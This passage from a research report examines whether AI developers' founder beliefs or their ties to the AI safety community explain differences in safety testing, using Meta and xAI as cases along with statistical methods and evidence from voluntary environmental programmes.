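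| Closed release | Reluctance to report a danger that would block publication | Meta can admit high risk and still release behind safeguards, but discloses less when it opens the weights |
| Legal duties | Little effect before 2026 | A jump in 2026, on the subjects named in the law, at every company it covers |

Capability explains the July cyber rating well, because the rating rose when the hacking scores did. Meta's framework also ties testing to capability, since the company would typically start to examine cyber risk once a model can code to a certain standard. But capability doesn't explain why Meta disclosed less about Llama 4 than about Llama 3. Researchers could check the capability explanation by running the publicly available parts of the 2026 tests on both Llama models, whose weights are public, to see whether Meta had missed anything alarming.

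California's law may explain the new section on loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and Meta's revised framework arrived three months after the law took effect. The framework also lets employees report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, a phrase from the law's whistleblower protections, so Meta clearly wrote it with the law in mind. But the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, and more than 150 pages goes well beyond a summary. Some of the extra detail is probably due to Wang or his staff.

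After an alarming test result, Meta can launch a closed model more easily than an open one. Under the 2025 framework, Meta would have had to hold back a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk, which is very hard when anyone can modify the weights. With a closed model, the company can report high risk, add safeguards and launch. This could make Meta more willing to look for danger, although its expensive trials on Llama 3, an open model, are evidence against that.

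Some of the tests Meta used came from its new staff's earlier work. They include WMDP and MASK, which tests honesty. Hendrycks's centre and Scale built both together, but both are public, so developers without those connections can also use them.

Zuckerberg stayed in charge throughout, and it is unclear how much his own views changed. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published in July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it made open. A year later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he complained again, finding it surprising that many AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom" and arguing that concentrating power in a few hands was itself unsafe. He also proposed an independent board with a role in governing AI safety, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026).

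If founder belief means Zuckerberg's belief, then a dismissive founder acquired ties to the safety community, his belief changed only modestly, and testing expanded. If the law, the models and the release policy had stayed the same, this would be the best evidence so far that such ties influence testing. It would also be evidence that a founder can delegate safety to someone more worried than he is.

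### Subtracting another company's change

A before-and-after comparison can't tell Wang's effect from that of a law that took effect in the same year. Economists often deal with this by using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at a similar organisation that didn't experience the event:

(Meta after − Meta before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The method removes the effect of anything that influenced both companies equally, including new laws and general improvements in testing. It relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without Wang, Meta's testing would have changed by as much as the other company's did.

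Suppose a panel scores disclosed testing out of ten, and Meta rises from 3 to 8. If the comparison company rises from 1 to 5, the estimated effect of the new leadership is 5 − 4 = 1 point. If the comparison company instead rises from 8 to 9, the estimate is 5 − 1 = 4 points. Because the choice of company can change the estimate fourfold, researchers need to justify that choice on grounds that don't depend on the estimate it produces.

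They would also need to ask the same questions about every model and have several scores from before June 2025, to check that the two companies' scores had been moving together. Llama 4 alone is a poor starting point because Meta's disclosures dipped just before Wang arrived, so the comparison could overstate his effect. Studies of job training schemes face the same problem. People's earnings often dip just before they enter a scheme, so a simple comparison attributes to the scheme a recovery that would have happened anyway. In the example, a Llama 3 score of 5 would cut Meta's rise from five points to three.

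xAI is perhaps the most useful comparison. It faces the same American laws, its models improved quickly too, and Musk ran it throughout. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August 2025, the company already named loss of control as one of two main categories of risk, eight months before Meta added it to its framework. A year later xAI was disclosing much more cyber testing and a section on AI research. Since a developer without a new leader expanded its testing so much, some of Meta's increase would probably have happened without Wang.

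But xAI had its own upheavals in the same period, losing much of its safety staff and becoming part of SpaceX. It also published no comparable account of its tests before June 2025, so the trends cannot be checked. xAI named loss of control as a risk, but its tests in that area covered little beyond honesty and flattery, while Meta's went much further. Wang's arrival may have made the most difference to Meta's testing for loss of control.

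Other candidates have different problems:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already testing extensively, so their scores had less room to rise. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows that by November 2025 OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and Anthropic was using tests from outside specialists.
- Mistral kept a dismissive founder, but it is a smaller European company with less capable models, and it signed the European code that Meta refused.
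- DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud work under different laws and disclose too little to score.
- Amazon resembles Meta in some ways. It is a large American company with an unworried founder, and it also published its first framework in February 2025. But it changed the head of its own AI group in December 2025.

A weighted average of several companies might track Meta's earlier record better than any one of them, but Meta has too few well-documented models from before Wang to choose the weights reliably. Researchers could at least repeat the calculation for each of the other companies as if it had changed its leader in June 2025. If several of them show an apparent effect as large as Meta's, the result for Meta could easily be due to chance.

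Even a comparison with an ideal company would not isolate the effect of Wang's beliefs. It would remove the effects of anything that happened to both companies, but Wang's beliefs, his connections, the staff from Scale and the money for better models all arrived only at Meta, so the comparison would measure their combined effect. To separate the effect of his beliefs, researchers would need a later change that affected only some of these factors, such as Wang leaving while his safety staff stayed.

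## How much of the gap could founder belief explain, and which comparisons avoid the problem?

Meta's leadership, staff, legal duties and ties to the AI safety community all changed within about a year, so its record can't show how much of the gap between developers comes from founders' beliefs. That depends on how much the developers with ties to the community would have tested without those ties, which nobody can observe.

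### Splitting the gap in two

Let A be the percentage of developers with ties that test thoroughly, and C the percentage of weak-tie developers that do. The observed gap is A − C. Let B be the percentage of developers with ties that would have tested thoroughly without them. Subtracting B and adding it back changes nothing, so

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The first bracket is the effect of ties on the developers that have them. The second is selection bias, the difference there would be between the two groups if neither had ties.

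Suppose A is 80, C is 20 and B is 70. Then

80 − 20 = (80 − 70) + (70 − 20) = 10 + 50

Ties account for 10 of the 60 points, so a simple comparison overstates their effect sixfold. If B were 20, the comparison would be unbiased. B could also be lower than C, for instance if people from the community had sought out the most reckless developers in the hope of changing them. With B at 10, ties would have an effect of 70 points, more than the gap itself.

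Differences in model capability, funding and regulation may also contribute to the bias. If they are unrelated to belief, then

belief's part of the gap = (difference in the share of worried founders) × (how much worry raises testing when there are no ties)

Suppose 95% of developers with ties to the AI safety community have worried founders, compared with 35% of other developers, and that worry raises the chance of thorough testing by 60 percentage points. This difference in founder belief then accounts for 0.60 × 60 = 36 points of the gap, and other differences account for the remaining 14 points of bias. If the community caused some of that worry, part of the 36 points is due to its earlier influence.

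### What nine developers can show

By June 2026, four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had tested broadly, meaning they had disclosed tests in all four fields: biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, and misalignment. A strict coding would count only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having strong ties to the AI safety community. xAI, which has one well-known adviser, would be among the other six. All three developers with strong ties tested broadly, compared with one of the other six. The risk ratio, which divides the first group's rate by the second's, is 1 ÷ (1/6) = 6.

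Fisher's exact test measures how likely a split this uneven would be by chance. There are 84 ways to choose three companies out of nine, and in four of them, all three are among the four broad testers. If ties had been assigned at random, the probability of this result would be 4/84, or 0.048.

That is just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but small changes in the coding would raise it above the threshold. xAI's August 2026 model card covers enough new areas that a generous researcher might count the company as a broad tester. Meta could count as having ties because of the staff who came with Alexandr Wang, and xAI because of Dan Hendrycks.

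| Developers with ties | xAI doesn't test broadly | xAI tests broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 of 3 against 1 of 6; 4/84 = 0.048 | 3 of 3 against 2 of 6; 10/84 = 0.119 |
| Those three and Meta | 4 of 4 against 0 of 5; 1/126 = 0.008 | 4 of 4 against 1 of 5; 5/126 = 0.040 |
| Those three and xAI | 3 of 4 against 1 of 5; 21/126 = 0.167 | 4 of 4 against 1 of 5; 5/126 = 0.040 |
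| Those three, Meta and xAI | 4 of 5 against 0 of 4; 5/126 = 0.040 | 5 of 5 against 0 of 4; 1/126 = 0.008 |

Every row is a defensible reading of the same public facts, yet the probabilities range from 0.008 to 0.167. A researcher who chose the coding after seeing the results could get a low or a high probability. The test also treats the nine companies as independent. If Anthropic and OpenAI count as one case because of their shared history, there are eight cases, and the first probability rises from 0.048 to 3/28, or 0.107.

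Even a very small p-value would rule out only chance as an explanation for the gap. With 900 developers in the same proportions, the test would strongly reject chance, but selection bias could still explain the whole gap.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a way to measure how easily a confounder could explain a result. A confounder has two links, one to the supposed cause and one to the outcome. Suppose worried founders are *a* times as common at developers with ties as at the others, and that worry makes a developer *b* times as likely to test, whatever its ties. The largest risk ratio that worry could then produce by itself is

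(*a* × *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

The E-value is the strength both links would need if they were equally strong. Setting *a* and *b* to the same number and solving for an observed risk ratio RR gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains how to adapt the formula to other measures of effect. Counting xAI as a broad tester gives a risk ratio of 3, for which the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. The E-value for the risk ratio of 6 is about 11.5.

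These figures don't account for uncertainty in the observed ratio. Researchers can also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, as *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* describes. With so few developers, the interval around the ratio of 3 includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. The second E-value is therefore 1, because the data are consistent with no effect even without a confounder.

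Worried founders are the ones who seek ties, so they could plausibly be 5.4 times as common at developers with ties as at developers without them. If few worried founders lack ties, the ratio becomes very large.

The link from belief to testing is more doubtful. Meta ran human trials on Llama 3 under leaders who played down the danger, and xAI didn't get a good grade despite Musk's warnings. A weak link here would limit how much of the gap belief could explain, because the formula never gives more than *b*, however large *a* is. If worry makes a developer only 2.5 times as likely to test, belief alone can't explain a risk ratio of 3.

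The nine developers allow a rough estimate of both links. With strong ties counted strictly and xAI counted as a broad tester, the gap is 67 points (100% against 33%), a ratio of 3. All three developers with strong ties have worried leaders, as do two of the other six, xAI and Z.ai, so *a* is 3. Among those six, one of the two with worried leaders tests broadly, as does one of the four without, so *b* is 2. Belief could produce a ratio of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, and a ratio of 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 would remain for ties or other causes.

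If Zhang Peng of Z.ai counts as silent, *a* is 6 and *b* is 5. Founder belief could then produce a ratio of 30 ÷ 10 = 3, which would explain the whole gap.

| Coding | Observed gap | Weak-tie developers with worried leaders that test broadly | Points that belief explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI tests broadly, Zhang silent | 67 | 1 of 1 | 67 |
| xAI tests broadly, Zhang worried | 67 | 1 of 2 | 17 |
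| xAI doesn't test broadly, Zhang worried | 83 | 0 of 2 | None |
| xAI doesn't test broadly, Zhang silent | 83 | 0 of 1 | None |

In the last two rows, the estimated contribution of founder belief is slightly negative, because Meta tests broadly without a worried founder and no weak-tie developer with a worried founder does so. Founder belief could explain none of the gap or all of it, depending on how a researcher classifies two companies. Claiming that belief has been ruled out, or that it accounts for most of the gap, goes well beyond the data.

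### When adjustment runs out of developers

Comparing developers whose founders have the same belief works only if, at each level of belief, some developers have ties to the AI safety community and others don't. None of the nine developers has both a dismissive leader and strong ties, and only xAI and Z.ai might have both a worried leader and weak ties.

A regression will produce an estimate for companies with dismissive founders and ties to the safety community, even though nobody has observed such a company. Suppose developers with worried founders and ties average 8 out of 10 for testing, those with worried founders and no ties average 5, and those with dismissive founders and no ties average 2. A standard regression assumes that ties add the same amount for everyone, so it predicts 2 + 3 = 5 for a company with a dismissive founder and ties. The true score might be 2 if the founder ignores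 the advisers, or 7 if the company had the most to learn from them.

The comparison needed depends on the question. A researcher estimating how ties to the AI safety community affected Anthropic needs founders who worried about AI risk but had no such ties, and there are one or two. For a funder deciding whether an adviser would change anything at Mistral, the lessons would have to come from founders who dismissed the risk but had ties to the community, and there are none.

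The more closely founder belief and ties to the safety community go together, the less precisely their separate effects can be estimated. If *r* is the correlation between them, an ordinary regression on *n* developers estimates the effect of ties about as precisely as it would with *n* × (1 − *r*²) developers whose beliefs and ties were unrelated. With Zhang coded as worried, *r*² is 0.4 and the nine developers are equivalent to 5.4. With Zhang coded as silent, *r*² is 0.625 and they are equivalent to 3.4. Adjusting for model capability and jurisdiction as well would leave almost no information about the effect of ties.

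Matching is a more cautious form of adjustment. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, used it to study an Ohio scheme for cutting pollution. They used each factory's earlier characteristics to estimate how likely it was to join, then paired each member with a non-member that had been about as likely to join. They warn that the comparison becomes unconvincing if the two groups differ widely. Matching makes such differences visible because members without a close match drop out of the analysis. In a study of AI developers, Anthropic would probably drop out for lack of a close match.

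### Correcting for self-selection in industry programmes

Economists have faced the same problem with voluntary environmental programmes. Companies choose whether to join, and a manager who cares about pollution might join but would have polluted less even without the programme. Studies of these programmes have data on thousands of factories, including an official inventory of toxic releases that covers both members and non-members, but their results still changed a great deal with the method.

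The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989 to restore its reputation after the Bhopal disaster. Members promised to reduce pollution, but nobody outside the industry checked whether they did. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed about 1,500 firms and found that the dirtier ones were more likely to join. On a scale that compared each firm's emissions with those of similar facilities, members improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members, a statistically significant difference.

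King and Lenox then tried to remove lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. The estimate became −0.070, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only firms that joined or left during the study could contribute to this comparison, and there were few of them. The same problem would arise with AI developers, because comparing a company only with itself can't measure the effect of ties that never change.

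Gamper-Rabindran and Finger re-examined the programme in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants. In a regression that ignored self-selection, membership was associated with 22% to 24% more pollution per employee. To correct for self-selection, they used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a firm joins but shouldn't otherwise affect pollution at the plant in question. For example, if local pressure on a New Jersey plant helps persuade its owner to join, the owner's Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons that have little to do with Louisiana.

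After this correction the difference fell to between 3% and 5%, which was not statistically significant. About four-fifths of the apparent harm was due to the kind of firm that joined. The method depends on sound instruments, and some of these are debatable, including whether the firm had been a member the year before, which presumably reflects the same management attitudes as its current membership. The main estimate stayed at 5% without that instrument.

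Self-selection made Responsible Care look worse than it was, but it would make ties to the AI safety community look more effective than they are if worried founders seek them out. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that nobody can know the direction of the bias in advance, and this applies to AI developers too. A company with a poor safety record might recruit a well-known adviser to improve its image, just as polluting firms joined Responsible Care.

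Researchers disagreed even more about 33/50, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Releases fell by about half. *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) corrected for self-selection and still found that joining led to a significant fall in chemical firms' releases between 1991 and 1993. A review in Resources, *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, puts the effects of voluntary programmes at between zero and 28%, with 33/50 far above the others.

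Gamper-Rabindran got a different result in 2006 when she left out two ozone-depleting chemicals that an international treaty was already phasing out. In most industries, participants cut their releases no more than other companies did, according to Griffiths and colleagues. Her study and Khanna and Damon's both corrected for self-selection, so that correction alone didn't settle the question. Part of the earlier result may have come from a law that applied to everyone. The choice of measure also matters for AI. A count of all disclosed tests would include ones that new laws encourage, so a count of purely voluntary tests might show a different gap.

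Another dispute was over the baseline, because companies could claim credit for reductions they had made since 1988, three years before the programme began. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not the Khanna of the 1999 study) found in 2007 that the programme's effect disappeared once they accounted for these earlier cuts. Similarly, if an AI developer was already expanding its tests when it took on an adviser, the expansion will seem to be a result of the advice.

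Later studies used data on individual factories. In *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, Bi and Khanna (2008) report that participating companies owned 5,832 factories, of which only 1,033 had taken part. They found that the factories that took part cut releases at an annual rate 35% higher than the others. In the published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) note that the effect looks weaker in company-level data. Coding a whole AI developer as having ties could hide a real effect in the same way if the adviser works with only one team.

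By contrast, Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, compared factories only within companies that had joined. Among 2,034 factories, those that had made their own commitment did no better than the rest. Factories in one company share a chief executive, so this comparison comes closer to holding leaders' attitudes fixed. The effect disappeared, as we'd expect if the companies' attitudes had produced the difference. But factories that hadn't committed may have copied the methods of those that had, which would hide a real effect.

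Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of WasteWise, a programme for reducing rubbish, which found that companies with a committed chief executive were more likely to submit their annual reports. The researchers couldn't tell whether those companies also produced less waste, because they had no data on non-members. Anyone who measures AI testing through voluntary disclosures has the same difficulty.

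These programmes resemble published safety frameworks more than ties to the AI safety community, since joining one means making a public promise. Research on them shows that the bias can account for most of an apparent effect, and that careful researchers with far better data can still disagree. It doesn't show how large the bias is among AI developers.

### Designs that rely less on adjustment

A better design is to study a developer whose leader or ties to the AI safety community changed for a reason unrelated to how much testing it was going to do. Every such design avoids assuming that founders are comparable, but it requires a different assumption.

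| Design | What it could estimate | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A leader dies, falls ill or retires | The effect of belief while ties stay the same | The board doesn't use the vacancy to change course |
| A law requires certain tests | How far belief holds back testing that nobody requires | Companies don't respond before the law applies |
| Belief and ties disagree | The effect of either one alone | The reason for the mismatch doesn't itself affect testing |
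| Safety staff change employers | The effect of one kind of tie | They don't choose employers that had already decided to test |
| Outsiders offer help to developers picked at random | The effect of ties on those that accept | The offer affects testing only through the help |
| Internal records show who proposed each test | What would have happened without the tie | The records are complete and nobody wrote them for show |

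**Unchosen changes of leader**, such as a death, could help estimate how much worry raises testing, which is the least certain number in the formula for belief's part of the gap. The successor would have to hold a different view, and the company's advisers and evaluators would have to stay. Such cases are rare because boards often promote a deputy who agrees with the old leader, and many founders of AI companies are young. None is well known among the nine developers. A researcher could include smaller developers, but would learn little from a death at a company that runs few tests.

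A law requiring every developer to test its models for cyberattack capabilities would remove most of the influence of founders' beliefs on whether those tests happen. Researchers could then compare required and optional tests at the same company. If a company whose founder dismissed the risks did the required tests as well as its rivals but skipped the optional ones, lack of skill or money would be a poor explanation for the difference. Either the founder's beliefs or the company's ties to the AI safety community could still explain it.

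Current laws are not well suited to a before-and-after comparison. California's doesn't prescribe particular tests, and developers can decline to sign the European code. Companies also act before deadlines. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so comparing the months just before and after a deadline would miss much of the law's effect.

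A law that makes developers hire outside evaluators would almost certainly require testing too, so it would not work as an instrument for ties. To work, it would have to affect testing only through the evaluators.

Companies whose ties to the safety community don't match their founders' beliefs are easy to look for, and they bear directly on how much of the gap founder belief explains. But a mismatch usually has a cause of its own. For example, a dismissive founder who hires a safety adviser may be responding to a scandal that would have led to more testing anyway. The most useful mismatches are accidental, as when a developer buys a small company for its engineers and acquires its safety researchers too. Researchers should list the cases before looking at what the companies test, because the cases they remember afterward are likely to be those with striking results.

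**Moves of safety staff.** These are much more common than changes of founder, and researchers can study them one field at a time. Suppose a virologist from a safety organisation joins a developer. Over the next year its biology testing score rises from 3 to 7, and its cyber score rises from 4 to 6. Subtracting one change from the other gives

(7 − 3) − (6 − 4) = 2 points

This comparison is a difference-in-differences within one company, so a founder who became more worried about AI in general wouldn't distort the result, as they could in a comparison of whole companies. The comparison fails if the founder became worried about biology in particular and hired the virologist for that reason, so the researcher should check whether biology testing had started to rise before the hire. If the virologist taught colleagues habits that also improved their cyber tests, the estimate would be too low.

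Departures are useful in the same way if the person left for reasons unrelated to testing. A specialist who moves for a partner's job makes a better comparison than one who resigns in protest.

**Random offers.** None of the designs above uses randomization, but a funder could introduce it by offering free evaluations to a randomly chosen half of a list of developers. The comparison should then be between everyone who received an offer and everyone who didn't, because comparing only those who accepted would bring back self-selection.

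Suppose the offers raise the share of developers with an outside evaluator from 10% to 40%, and the share that test thoroughly from 20% to 29%. If the offer matters only through the evaluator, the effect on developers that accept because of it is

(29 − 20) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 30 points

The Ohio study gives a reason to doubt that condition. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest polluters to join the scheme, and 44 did. Griffiths and colleagues found that the invited factories significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined, so attention from a regulator may have been enough to cause the reductions. An offer from a non-profit is less of a threat, but it could still prompt a developer to run tests in-house. If it did, comparing developers that received an offer with those that didn't would still be valid, but the estimate of 30 points would be too high.

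The larger difficulty is that there are too few leading developers for a lottery to balance the two groups. An experiment would therefore have to rely on smaller companies, including those that adapt open-weight models. Their founders may respond differently from Zuckerberg or Mensch, and their models have fewer dangerous capabilities to find.

Internal records are probably the most informative source for the largest developers, because studying them doesn't require a large number of companies or a lucky accident. They can also show whether a founder hired an adviser to get a test done, in which case the founder's belief would be the earlier cause.

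Records have their own biases, because lawyers choose which documents reach a court, people who expect to be sued write carefully, and a founder may settle things in conversation without leaving a record. Researchers could limit the selection problem by examining every major release over several years instead of only famous decisions, and by having readers judge each release without knowing how the developer scored.

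Such a review would estimate B in the original formula, the amount of testing that would have happened without ties. If 16 of 20 releases at developers with ties had thorough tests, and reviewers judged from the records that 14 would probably have had them anyway, A would be 80% and B would be 70%.
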